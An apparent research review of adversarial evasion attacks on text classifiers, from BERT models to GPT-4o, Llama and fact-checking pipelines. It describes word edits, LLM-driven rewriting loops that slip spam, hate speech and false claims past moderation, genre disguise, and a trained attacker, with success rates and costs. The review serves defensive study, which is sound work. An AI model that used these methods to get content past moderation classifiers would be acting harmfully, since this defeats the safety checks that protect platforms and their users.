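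*Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) compared word and character edits on film reviews. All five target models were BERT or similar models of its generation, although the title calls them large language models. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces whole words, changed two or three words per review on average and fooled the models 80% to 100% of the time. An attack that imitates typing errors changed fewer than two words per review and succeeded 50% to 90% of the time, but it needed 339 to 381 queries per review, compared with 85 to 135 for BERT-ATTACK. A third attack, which took its replacements from a short fixed list, needed only about two queries per review but succeeded 10% to 40% of the time.

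All of the reported success rates are multiples of ten, which suggests that there were few test reviews, so the differences between models mean little. But the difference in the number of queries is large enough to matter. Vitorino and colleagues point out that an attacker may not be able to send hundreds of near-identical texts to a working system, so a weaker attack that needs few queries may be more practical.

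### Asking the model to write the edits

By 2023, attackers could use a language model to make the edits. *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, which prompts the target model to produce adversarial examples against itself. The prompt gives the original text with its correct label, instructs the model to write a new version that keeps the meaning but should receive a different label, and specifies one of nine kinds of edit, ranging from changing at most two letters to rephrasing the whole sentence. A stronger version includes five examples of the edit in the prompt.

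The program then rejects word and character edits that change more than 15% of the words, along with any edit that strays too far from the original meaning. In its full form, it tries all nine kinds of edit on each text and keeps a version that fools the model, if there is one. The full form flipped 75.23% of the labels that GPT-3.5 had got right on short film reviews. The average over six test sets, most of which involve judging the relationship between two sentences, was 48.34%.

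The results for single kinds of edit, all with the five examples in the request, are much lower:

| Edit requested from GPT-3.5 | Success on film reviews | Average over six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell up to two words | 3.13% | 10.05% |
| Change up to two letters | 18.87% | 16.58% |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 6.44% | 6.76% |
| Add up to two neutral words | 33.66% | 13.36% |
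| Paraphrase the sentence | 39.18% | 14.96% |
| Change the sentence structure | 48.87% | 16.99% |
| Any of the nine edits | 75.23% | 48.34% |

Synonym replacement, the method TextFooler uses, was PromptAttack's weakest edit on average, probably because of how PromptAttack searches for replacements. TextFooler measures which words the classifier relies on and tries dozens of replacements for each, whereas PromptAttack has a model choose the words without those measurements. On film reviews, the most successful edits rework the whole sentence, so the 75% only partly reflects small changes.

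Some of the small changes also altered the meaning. In a review that described a film as no fun "unless you enjoy really bad movies", a one-letter edit turned "bad" into "sad", and GPT-3.5 changed its answer from negative to positive. Most readers would probably still call the sentence negative, but it no longer makes the same criticism. In another review, the only edit added "simply" to "this just felt like it did". This did not change the complaint, but GPT-3.5 again switched its answer to positive.

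### Why the success rates fell

Two recent studies report far lower success rates for attacks of this kind. In 2025, Sultana and colleagues ran PromptAttack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, using five datasets that covered spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 1.15% across the ten combinations of model and dataset, and in seven of them it changed no labels. A rate of 1.15% is equivalent to one success in 87 texts.

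These numbers are low even though the test favoured the attacker. Sultana and colleagues used the full version with all nine edits and five examples of each, and switched off both of its quality filters. An altered text could therefore count as a success even if it had drifted from the original. They conclude that minor changes and noise no longer easily mislead modern models.

However, the two experiments used different datasets as well as different models. The 2023 study used film reviews and pairs of sentences, none of which were in the retest. The label of a one-line review may depend on a single phrase, while a spam message can contain an offer, a deadline and a request to reply, any of which may be enough to identify it as spam. To isolate the effect of the newer models, someone would have to run PromptAttack on GPT-4o with the original film reviews.

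GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B misclassified many of the same messages once an LLM had rewritten the text, so the retest also does not show that these models are hard to fool in general. The messages were therefore probably not too clear-cut to misclassify, and the models probably did not refuse to help with the attack. PromptAttack's edits were too small or too poorly aimed.

He and colleagues tested older attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 demonstrations in the prompt and no way for the attacker to query the model. As a stand-in, they fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on the same three tasks, where its accuracy was between 90.9% and 94.8%. They ran TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and BadCharacter against the stand-in, allowing up to 16 changes per text, and then gave the altered texts to Llama.

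The largest drop in recall was 0.08 for toxic comments, 0.10 for advertisements for illegal goods and 0.12 for negative film reviews. Recall on the film reviews was 0.953 before the attack, so about 83% of negative reviews still received the right label afterwards. Of the four programs, only TextFooler had more than a negligible effect.

He and colleagues read this as evidence that few-shot classifiers have different weaknesses from traditional ones. The experiment can't establish that, because it used a newer and larger model than BERT and also deprived the attacker of the feedback these programs depend on. TextFooler had already done badly without that feedback in Jin and colleagues' original tests. When they gave BERT long film reviews that had fooled an older neural network, it classified 87.9% of them correctly, only three points below its accuracy on unaltered reviews. The older network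 got 85.1% right on examples that had fooled BERT.

| Test | Feedback from the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on BERT, short film reviews (Jin and colleagues) | Confidence scores | Accuracy falls from 86.0% to 11.5% |
| TextFooler's examples from an older network, given to BERT, long film reviews (Jin and colleagues) | None | 87.9% classified correctly |
| PromptAttack on GPT-3.5, short film reviews (Xu, Kong and colleagues) | Label for each of nine versions | 75.23% of correct labels flip |
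| PromptAttack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, spam, abuse and fake news (Sultana and colleagues) | Label for each of nine versions | 0% to 1.15% of correct labels flip |
| Four older attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, via a BERT stand-in (He and colleagues) | None | Recall falls by at most 0.08 to 0.12 |

Lack of feedback is enough to explain most of what He and colleagues saw, since the same thing happened between two models of BERT's generation. It can't explain the PromptAttack retest, because the attacker could check every version against the real target. A better explanation for that result is that the newer models are robust to small, unguided edits, although the change of tasks may account for part of the difference.

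An attack can also succeed without access to the target model. Xu, Kong and colleagues used PromptAttack with Llama 2 7B to generate adversarial examples, and 54.55% of the film reviews fooled GPT-3.5. They also tested GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE, a curated set of adversarial texts that other researchers had built against BERT-type models, and 33.04% of its film reviews fooled the model. Both collections include edits to whole sentences, which may transfer better than a synonym chosen to exploit one model.

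Neither Sultana and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested TextFooler itself, with access to confidence scores and hundreds of queries, against a current LLM classifier. The nearest evidence is the BODEGA benchmark from the previous section, where attacks with that much access did better against Gemma 7B than against BERT on most tasks. An operator can remove much of the access these attacks need by hiding the scores and limiting repeated submissions.

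### Words that flip many texts

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that existing attack programs often succeed by changing only one word. Of the film reviews that TextFooler altered and that fooled a BERT model, 49.2% differed from the original by a single word. The same words also recurred across successful attacks. For example, a news classifier repeatedly labeled business stories as technology stories when "online" was added.

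A likely reason is that a classifier learns which words tend to appear with which label in its training data. "Online" is common in technology news, so the classifier treats it as evidence for that category even in an article about a supermarket's profits. This association is useful on ordinary text, but an attacker can exploit it by adding the word.

To measure how much influence a word *w* has, the researchers take every text that the classifier gets right and try the word in place of each existing word in turn. Its flip capability is

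$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{texts that } w \text{ can flip from at least one position}}{\text{texts classified correctly}}$$

The classifier's robustness is then one minus the average flip capability over its vocabulary *V*:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w)$$

Trying about 30,000 words in every position took 197 hours on a graphics processor for a set of news articles and 115 hours for film reviews. The paper therefore gives a shortcut. It replaces the word at position *k* with a neutral placeholder to get a text $s_k$, and calculates the gradient, which shows how the probability of the correct label *y* responds to small changes in the placeholder's embedding. The effect of putting in word *w* is then approximately

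$$\log f(y \mid s_k) + \nabla \log f(y \mid s_k) \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{placeholder}})$$

Here *f* is the classifier's probability for *y*, and *e* is an embedding. One gradient per position gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary, so the program only has to test the most promising words on the classifier.

The most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30 of them, could flip BERT's classification of up to 38.7% of the news articles and 49.4% of the film reviews. All but the weakest 5% of words could flip at least 6.5% of the articles and 12.4% of the reviews.

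These figures measure the share of texts that a word can flip, and many different words can flip the same text. The figures therefore do not mean that 30 words cause half of all errors. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), an MIT News article, makes a similar claim, reporting that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all label reversals in some applications. On film reviews, the robustness score was 83.8%, so the average word could flip 16.2% of the reviews. Even if the top 0.1% of words flipped every review, they would make up only 0.001 ÷ 0.162, or about 0.6%, of all successful pairings of a word with a review.

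Flip capability also doesn't account for meaning, so replacing "dull" with "superb" counts as a flip. The researchers' attack program, SP-Attack, therefore adds checks. It tries the 50 words with the highest flip capability at different positions and chooses a successful version that reads fluently and stays close to the original. It counts the result only if the embeddings of the original and changed sentences are similar enough.

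With these checks in place, SP-Attack flipped BERT's label on 82.7% of the news articles and 93.5% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly. TextFooler, which can change any number of words, flipped 65.2% and 72.4%. Human raters judged that 93% of SP-Attack's altered film reviews kept their original label, compared with 69% of TextFooler's. If the rated reviews are typical, about 87% of the correctly classified reviews had a valid one-word attack (0.935 × 0.93).

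An outsider could not easily repeat this, because finding the powerful words requires the model's gradients. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues suggest that an insider could calculate a list of these words and leak it. The recipient would not need access to the weights and could try a few dozen words instead of searching the whole dictionary.

The MIT results are compatible with PromptAttack's failure on GPT-4o. The main experiments used BERT and a smaller version of it, and the standard BERT has 110 million parameters, less than 1/600 as many as Llama-3-70B. The results therefore provide little evidence about LLMs that classify from an instruction, but they are relevant to the many small fine-tuned classifiers still in use. Some of these check the output of chatbots. Chandler gives the example of a bank that wants to catch any chatbot reply a customer could take for financial advice. The researchers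 also retrained their classifiers on altered examples, with mixed success, as a later section describes.

### Do newer versions resist better?

Tests that follow the same model families over time show a less regular pattern than the steady improvement suggested by the fall from GPT-3.5's 48% to GPT-4o's 1%. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), which has grown since its first release, compares successive versions of GPT (3.5 to 4o), Llama (1 to 3) and Qwen (1.5 to 3).

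The researchers gave each version of the model the same adversarial texts and instructions, which others had built on different models, so the versions are easy to compare. In one film review, an attack had changed "happy to listen to them" to "jovial to listen to them". The researchers altered the instruction, the demonstrations and the text to be classified, separately and in combination. An ordinary spammer can change only the text, so the overall results include attacks that such a spammer could not carry out.

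GPT-4 and GPT-4o were somewhat more robust overall than GPT-3.5. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, however, did worse on altered classification tasks than the versions immediately before and after it, even though it resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor. The Llama 3 models did much worse than expected for a newer generation, and neither the Llama nor the Qwen family improved consistently from one version to the next. Larger models were not reliably more robust either. PromptAttack without the five examples also fooled Llama 2 13B more often than Llama 2 7B, with average success rates of 63.20% and 50.82%.

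Llama 3 did poorly in Liu and colleagues' tests, whereas Llama-3-70B was almost impossible to fool in the PromptAttack retest. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can be robust to some small changes and not to others. Liu and colleagues used other kinds of edit on other tasks, also altered the instructions, and included base models as well as ones trained to follow instructions.

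A provider can also affect the results by updating a model without changing its name. Liu and colleagues repeated their classification tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024, and found that minor updates could make existing weaknesses worse. A company that uses a classifier through an online service may therefore see its level of protection change from month to month without changing anything itself.

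None of the models in these comparisons dates from 2026, so the figures don't show how often a one-word or one-letter change would fool the newest systems. Because earlier versions had an uneven record, a better score on ordinary text is weak evidence that a new model will resist such changes. An operator can test this by rerunning a fixed set of altered texts, with labels that people have checked, whenever the model changes.

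## Rewriting a whole text with a language model

PromptAttack's small edits changed almost none of GPT-4o's labels. Sultana and colleagues changed more than half of the labels on four of the same five test sets by having a language model rewrite the entire text. The rewrites differ from the originals in tone, length and sentence structure, which classifiers use as evidence alongside the message itself.

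### Why a change of tone can move a label

A film review is negative because its writer thinks the film is bad. Many negative reviews are also angry, informal and full of exclamation marks, so a classifier can learn to treat anger as evidence of a negative review. This usually works, but a polite review can be just as negative as an angry one.

As a simplification, suppose that a classifier adds up the evidence from the message, *m(x)*, and the evidence from the style, *s(x)*:

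$$\log \frac{P(\text{negative})}{P(\text{positive})} = m(x) + s(x)$$

One example is the review "What a dreadful film! Lazy jokes, a hopeless lead, and I nearly walked out." If its message contributes 0.8 and its style 1.4 (all numbers here are invented), the total of 2.2 gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. Replacing "dreadful" with "awful" might lower the style term only to 1.1 and the probability to 0.87, because a synonym for an angry word is usually angry too.

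Now suppose someone rewrites the review in the style of a newspaper critic: "The humour relies on familiar material, the lead performance rarely convinces, and I considered leaving before the end." The complaints are the same, so the message still contributes 0.8. If the classifier associates measured prose with favourable reviews, the style term might fall to −1.2. The total is then −0.4, the probability of "negative" drops to 0.40, and the label changes to "positive". A real LLM does not compute separate scores for message and style, but its label can change in the same way whenever style affects its output strongly enough.

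This reliance on style also leads classifiers to flag harmless text as toxic. Sultana and colleagues gave Detoxify, a small toxicity classifier, a sentence telling people not to call anyone by a certain insult, and it scored the sentence 0.966 out of 1 for toxicity. The researchers also found that slang strongly affects how LLMs judge toxicity, and that LLMs avoid it when they rewrite a text to look harmless.

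### Rewriting with feedback from the classifier

Sultana and colleagues built two attack programs for an attacker who sees only the label. The more elaborate one, Dynamic Deceptor, uses a language model in four roles, each with its own prompt:

1. It explains why the classifier might have given the text its label.
2. It turns that explanation into rewriting instructions for this particular text.
3. It rewrites the text according to the instructions.
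4. It scores the new version from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original.

The program also submits the new version to the classifier. The attack succeeds if the label is now wrong and the similarity score is high enough. If either condition fails, the program requests a new explanation and revises the instructions. It stops after eight rounds of feedback.

In an invented run on the "dreadful film" review, the model lists the insults, the exclamation mark and the remark about walking out as reasons for the negative label. The instructions therefore specify a calmer tone. The first attempt reads "The comedy has a familiar charm, and the lead gives a relaxed performance." The classifier labels it positive, but the similarity score is only 3 because the complaints are gone. The revised instructions specify that each complaint must be kept, and the next attempt is the newspaper version above.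 The classifier also labels this version positive, and the similarity score is 8, so the program stops.

The explanation in the first step is a guess, unlike TextFooler's word ranking, which is based on measurements. A wrong guess wastes only one round, because the program tests every version on the classifier.

The simpler program, Static Deceptor, leaves out the explanation and gives the rewriting model the same general instructions every time. It reports back only whether the last version changed the label and whether it was similar enough to the original.

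### Success rates on GPT-4o, and what the rewrites lost

In the main tests, the same LLM classified the texts, rewrote them and checked their similarity. Sultana and colleagues attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the success rates are flip rates. These are the results for GPT-4o with a minimum similarity score of 7:

| Texts | Number sampled | Dynamic Deceptor | Static Deceptor |
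|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 100 | 51.5% | 25.3% |
| Second spam set | 300 | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 100 | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Toxic comments | 100 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| False political claims | 100 | 65.5% | 63.1% |

Some of these flips may be correct answers. Sultana and colleagues read the rewrites and found that the hateful and toxic texts had become less aggressive. In spam messages, placeholders had often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses. Some false claims had become fictional scenarios, which the similarity checker still rated as close to the originals. The researchers don't count such cases, so the true success rates could be well below those in the table.

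Their published examples show how this happens. One tweet rated a person out of ten and used an insult. The program instructed the rewriting model to remove any hateful or offensive language and make the tweet respectful. The rewritten tweet kept the rating and dropped the insult. It is still demeaning, so whether GPT-4o made a mistake depends on the labelling rules. In another example, the program removed the swearing from an angry comment to a Wikipedia editor but kept the accusation that the editor was damaging the site's credibility. A model can't follow an instruction to make a comment harmless while preserving its meaning if the abuse is part of that meaning.

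The political claims have a different problem, because rewriting can change what they assert. One claim blamed a congressman for a federal loan guarantee to a solar company that later failed. In the rewritten version, he had only supported the guarantee. That could be true even though the original claim is false, so one would have to check the new claim separately to determine whether GPT-4o made a mistake.

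A spam message may be useless to its sender without its link, even though it still counts as spam. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer could put the link back by hand. However, this would create a new text, and the link might be enough for the classifier to recognise it as spam. The success rate for messages with placeholders therefore does not apply to the messages a spammer would send.

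Some rewrites kept their purpose. One spam message told the recipient to call a number for an important announcement. The rewrite was a longer, more polite notice about billing, with the same number. The two versions share little wording, and an embedding model gave them a cosine similarity of 0.29. The same model gave 0.82 to a pair of sentences in which one called a project a complete success and the other called it a complete failure. GPT-4o rated that pair's similarity 1 out of 10. Sultana and colleagues use these cases to argue for using an LLM to check similarity. But an LLM checker also makes serious mistakes, as the fictional scenarios among the political claims show.

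The figures also vary from one run to the next. In a separate test with the same minimum similarity score, Dynamic Deceptor's success rate on GPT-4o was 69% for toxic comments and 59.5% for political claims, both about six points lower than the figures above. Success on spam text messages fell slightly, from 51.5% to 48.5%, when the minimum score was lowered to 5, although a lower minimum should make the attack easier. With samples of about 100 texts, a difference of a few points between the two programs is only weak evidence that one is better.

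### A weaker checker, and rewrites by a different model

Llama-3-70B's results look worse for the defender, partly because Llama is a lenient similarity checker. It never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5, so Sultana and colleagues set the minimum at 6. They also ran Dynamic Deceptor with GPT-4o as the rewriter and checker and Llama still as the classifier. This setup represents an attacker who does not know which model the website uses.

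| Texts classified by Llama-3-70B | Dynamic, rewritten by Llama | Static, rewritten by Llama | Dynamic, rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 74.0% | 53.1% |
| Second spam set | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 98.9% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| False political claims | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |

When Llama rewrote spam, many of Static Deceptor's successful messages were short fragments of the originals that Llama's checker had accepted as similar, so Static Deceptor may not be the better attack it appears to be. Llama's hate speech rewrites from the dynamic program had an average similarity score of 7.7 out of 10, but their average cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.10. Embeddings are an unreliable guide to meaning, as the success and failure example shows, but such a low average suggests that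 many of the tweets had changed beyond recognition. Sultana and colleagues therefore recommend GPT-4o as the checker.

With GPT-4o as both rewriter and checker, success on the political claims fell from 100% to 60.9%. A stricter similarity check would explain much of this drop, but the rewriter also changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. For the drop on toxic comments, Sultana and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that GPT-4o and Llama may have different standards for toxicity, so a comment mild enough by GPT-4o's standard could still be toxic by Llama's.

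The lowest figure in the last column is 47.8%, while PromptAttack reached at most 1.14% on the same classifier. PromptAttack also has the model rephrase whole sentences, but it prescribes the kind of edit in advance, whereas the Deceptor programs let the model change whatever it identifies as revealing the text's class. Many attacks succeeded in the first rounds, some without any feedback, so the freedom to rewrite seems to matter at least as much as the number of attempts.

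### Cost and transfer

Dynamic Deceptor cost an average of $0.070 per text with GPT-4o, and Static Deceptor cost $0.015. If rewriting a spam text message costs the same as rewriting the average text, each successful rewrite cost about 14 cents with Dynamic Deceptor (0.070 ÷ 0.515) and 6 cents with Static Deceptor (0.015 ÷ 0.253). The simpler static attack is therefore cheaper per success, even though it fails more often. Either amount is small for a message sent to thousands of people, but it adds up for someone who needs a new rewrite for every comment.

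Sultana and colleagues also tested the successful rewrites on smaller classifiers that had not been used in the attack, including a BERT model trained to detect toxic comments and a general-purpose classifier for spam and false claims.

| Rewrites that also fooled a smaller classifier | Made with GPT-4o | Made with Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| Second spam set | 99.3% | 98.9% |
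| Hateful or offensive tweets | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 68.5% | 90.9% |
| False political claims | 72.0% | 100% |

These rates are much higher than the transfer rates of word-replacement attacks, which exploit one model's sensitivities. An angry tone is useful evidence for almost any classifier trained on real comments, so a rewrite that removes it is likely to affect many of them.

A less alarming explanation for the 100% transfer rate on hate speech is that the rewrites removed the hatred from the tweets, in which case every accurate classifier should call them harmless. The classifiers' agreement cannot settle the question, because they would also agree if they all made the same error. Only human raters could determine whether the rewritten tweets are still hateful.

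The smaller classifiers were also easier targets than a current LLM. The general-purpose classifier caught only 90.2% of unaltered spam, so it would have missed some of these messages anyway. The results apply more to an organisation that runs an inexpensive classifier than to one that runs the newest LLM.

Sultana and colleagues found that different attacks flipped many of the same texts, and concluded that some texts are easier to disguise than others. They suggest that a dataset's owner could use the attacks to find these texts. An operator could then ask people to label the rewrites and check whether the vulnerable texts have something in common.

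### Disguising one genre as another

A rewrite can also move a text into a different genre. The "dreadful film" review could become a timetable of the evening: "19:30 Film starts. 19:50 The couple in front leave. 20:40 I count the ceiling lights." A reader can tell that the writer was bored, but the text contains no opinion words, so a classifier can only recognise it as a negative review by inferring why someone would write it.

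Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, tested this with mathematics problems. Their classifiers sort requests into mathematics, computer code and general text, so that a system can send each request to a suitable model. The researchers had GPT-4o disguise 500 problems from a standard mathematics test as coding tasks, at three levels, without changing the mathematical task. The lightest disguise added some programming vocabulary. The next put the problem under a function heading but left the mathematics in ordinary prose. The heaviest presented the problem as a software bug report.

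OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-Nano classified the disguised problems by following an instruction. The other classifiers either used the internal activations of Qwen3-32B, an open model, or were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The table shows how often each classifier still chose "mathematics".

| Classifier | No disguise | Vocabulary | Structure | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
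| GPT-5 | – | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5-Nano | – | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| Small network trained on Qwen3-32B's activations | 86.9% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Activation size in Qwen3-32B, no training | 97.9% | 92.3% | 80.7% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 42.3% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 0% |

GPT-5 had no trouble with programming vocabulary or a function heading, but it misclassified more than a third of the bug reports. GPT-5-Nano did much worse on the two heavier disguises. The main results don't include either model's score on undisguised problems, so the exact drop from that baseline is unknown, but GPT-5's score must have fallen by at least 34 points between the structural disguise and the bug report.

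The small trained network fell from 86.9% to 11.7% with the lightest disguise. It had learned to separate mathematics from code from 2,000 school-level word problems and 2,000 pieces of code. Programming terms appear almost only in the code there, so they are a reliable cue. Chen, Yang and Hayou attribute the drop to added programming terms moving a problem's average activations towards the coding examples, across the boundary the network had learned. RoBERTa did badly partly because it misclassified more than half of the harder test problems even without a disguise.

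The method in the fourth row does not train a network. For each of the *T* tokens in a text, it takes the list of *d* activations, $y_t$, calculates its length as a vector, and averages the results:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lVert y_t \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The method also measures how much the lengths of the activations vary, then picks the class whose typical values are closest. It ignores the activations' direction. It worked well against the two lighter disguises but failed completely on the bug reports. Its advantage also depended on the underlying model. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it recognised only 36.1% of the problems with added vocabulary.

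These results compare classifiers on one set of synthetic texts. Chen, Yang and Hayou call the disguised problems a controlled stress test and do not claim that the problems resemble what real users or attackers write. They ran the two GPT-5 models only to check that each of the three levels was harder than the last. A score of 64% therefore does not estimate how often GPT-5 would recognise a disguised spam message.

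Whether "mathematics" is still the right label for the bug reports also depends on what the system is for. If it is meant to choose the model most likely to find the answer, the label is still right, because the task has not changed. If the labels describe what a text looks like, a bug report could reasonably count as code. The researchers' instructions for open models define code as text that is primarily programming code, and mathematics partly by the text's main focus. A prose bug report built around an equation would probably be mathematics under these rules, but a person could hesitate over it.

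### Rewriting claims to fool a fact-checking system

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on four fact-checking systems that search for evidence about a claim, compare the evidence with the claim, and label the claim "true" or "false". A rewrite can cause an error by leading the search to the wrong evidence or by making the right evidence look as if it doesn't match the claim.

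The attack uses two agents, both based on GPT-4o. One rewrites the claim, and the other uses the results of earlier attempts to revise the rewriting agent's instructions. The attacker sees only the system's answer and can try ten times per claim.

A rewrite counts as a success only if it changes the classifier's answer and passes four checks. Two compare embeddings, one uses GPT-4o to check whether the main assertion is unchanged, and one uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini to check whether the text reads naturally. Three people judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims to set the minimum embedding similarities. They agreed perfectly on which texts read naturally, but less well on which pairs had the same meaning (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

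The researchers used 500 political statements that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated, and tried to make false claims pass as true and true claims as false. For comparison, they ran four older attacks that change words or characters, including TextFooler. Those attacks need confidence scores, which the fact-checking systems don't provide, so the researchers used a fine-tuned RoBERTa as a stand-in.

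| System | Accuracy before | Best older attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, with live web search | 86.20% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ICL, with Google search and a Qwen model | 71.20% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact, with Google search and GPT-4o-mini | 82.40% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster, with keyword matching | 61.00% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% |

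The success rates appear to count only claims that the system had first judged correctly. Perplexity, for example, judged 431 of the 500 claims correctly, and 86 successes out of 431 is 19.95%.

Most of ClaimBuster's 97% comes from claims for which it found no match. This older system looks for matching words in a collection of existing fact checks, and it often returned "not enough information" when a claim used different words. Bethany and colleagues counted that answer as wrong. A website that sends such claims to a human checker would lose time but would not publish a false verdict.

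Revising the instructions helped most where fixed instructions did poorly, adding 10.24 points against ICL and 5.40 against Perplexity, compared with 4.42 against Verifact and 2.00 against ClaimBuster. The attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four attempts, so a limit of ten submissions per claim offers little protection. Attacking each claim cost $0.30 to $0.50, several times the cost of Dynamic Deceptor, and took 45 to 90 seconds.

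Bethany and colleagues argue that rewriting, rather than direct access to the target, explains most of the rewriting agent's advantage over the older attacks. They note that even rewriting with fixed instructions succeeded 14.55% to 35.92% of the time on the three modern systems. But the agent had up to ten attempts at the real target, while the older attacks used RoBERTa as a stand-in. To isolate the effect of rewriting, the researchers would have to choose the rewrites using RoBERTa too, then submit them to the real target only once.

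They also link a system's vulnerability to how it searches for evidence, how closely it connects the search with the final judgement, and how accurate it was before the attack. Four systems are too few to separate these factors, and accuracy does not fit the pattern, since Verifact started out 11 points more accurate than ICL but was easier to fool.

Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and harder to read. On a standard readability scale, the reading level rose from roughly that of a 13- or 14-year-old to that of a university student. The rewrites were also more predictable to a language model, so they would not stand out as garbled text. Bethany and colleagues suggest that the extra length makes the main claim harder to find, and that complicated sentences are harder to compare with plainly written evidence. They have not tested either explanation by allowing only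 one kind of change at a time.

The rewrites also contained more cautious words, such as "might" and "reportedly", which can change whether a claim is true. If a film won two Oscars, "The film won three Oscars" is false, but "The film reportedly won three Oscars" could be true if a newspaper made the mistake. The check on the main assertion should reject such changes, but GPT-4o both wrote the text and performs the check. The human judges helped to set the similarity limits on a separate set of rewrites, and Bethany and colleagues leave human evaluation of the successful attacks to future work. Their success rates therefore have the same weakness as those of Sultana and colleagues, although four checks probably let fewer altered claims through than a single similarity score.

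Dynamic Deceptor had a 65.5% success rate against GPT-4o on political claims, while these attacks had success rates of 19.95% to 40.34% against modern fact-checking systems. Both studies used statements that PolitiFact had rated. GPT-4o had to judge each claim from its wording and some details about the speaker, whereas the fact-checking systems could look up evidence, which probably made them harder to mislead. The stricter checks on meaning would also lower the success rate.

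### Training a model to choose the changes

The rewriting programs start from scratch with each text. An attacker can instead train a model on many texts, so that it learns which changes work against a particular classifier. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for each result. Its model replaces only a few tokens in each text.

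The attacker is a version of BERT that suggests replacements for chosen tokens. During training, it replaces tokens at random positions and submits the altered text to the classifier. If *C(y | x)* is the classifier's confidence in the correct label *y*, the reward is the drop in that confidence:

$$r = C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid x')$$

Training then adjusts the attacker to increase

$$r \sum_{j \in S} \log A(t'_j \mid x)$$

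Here *S* is the set of positions that changed, and *A* is the probability the attacker gave to the replacement token $t'_j$. A replacement that greatly reduced the classifier's confidence becomes more likely in similar contexts, and one that raised it becomes less likely. Training changes only about 0.6 million of the attacker's 109.5 million parameters.

To attack a new text, the program ranks the tokens by importance, much as TextFooler does. It then tries up to 40 replacements for each of the top three and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence most.

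Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the program on BERT classifiers for natural language inference. In this task, the classifier decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacks changed only the second sentence. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Test set | Trained attacker | Same attacker, untrained | TextFooler |
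|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.03% (13) | 5.73% (18) | 4.00% (60) |
| MNLI, familiar types of text | 0.90% (15) | 3.00% (14) | 9.60% (78) |
| MNLI, new types of text | 0.80% (16) | 2.10% (32) | 8.30% (86) |

Training the attacker helped on all three test sets, but even the untrained attacker reduced accuracy to between 2% and 6%. Most of the effect therefore comes from BERT's suggestions and the search, which uses the classifier's confidence scores at every step. Attacks that use only the label reduced accuracy to similar levels, between 1.30% and 2.90%, but were allowed 1,000 queries.

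In many of these successes, the rewrite may have changed the correct answer. Suppose the first sentence is "The critic left before the final scene" and the second is "The critic missed the ending." The first implies the second. If "missed" is replaced with "described", it no longer does, so the classifier should change its answer. The researchers tried including similarity of meaning in the reward, but the final version for this task used only the drop in confidence and had no rule about grammar. In one published example, the program replaced the full stop with the letter "g", which left the meaning clear but produced an obvious typing error.

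The experiment shows how easily a trained program can find weaknesses in BERT when given its confidence scores. It did not include an LLM that classifies from an instruction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained each attacker against the same classifier they later tested it on, so the results don't show whether the replacements it learned would fool a different classifier.

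## Misleading material added to the text

An attacker can leave the original text unchanged and add other material next to it. People can still read the message, but the added material can influence the classifier's label. A study by He and colleagues tested three attacks of this kind on few-shot classifiers, assuming the attacker couldn't query the target. Under those conditions, TextFooler and three similar programs lowered recall by at most 0.12, while some of the additions lowered it to zero.

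The main target was the same Llama 3.1 8B classifier, with 32 randomly selected demonstrations. Its three tasks were again to find negative film reviews, toxic comments, and advertisements for illegal goods or services. Each task had two labels, and the researchers altered only texts that belonged to the class the classifier was meant to find.

The researchers tried many versions of each attack on the Llama classifier and reported the best one, or one that did nearly as well with less added text. A real attacker without feedback would have to guess which version to use, so these results show what a well-chosen version can do. They then ran the same versions on DeepSeek V3.1 without searching for better ones, which is closer to the blind attack they describe.

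### Claims about the label

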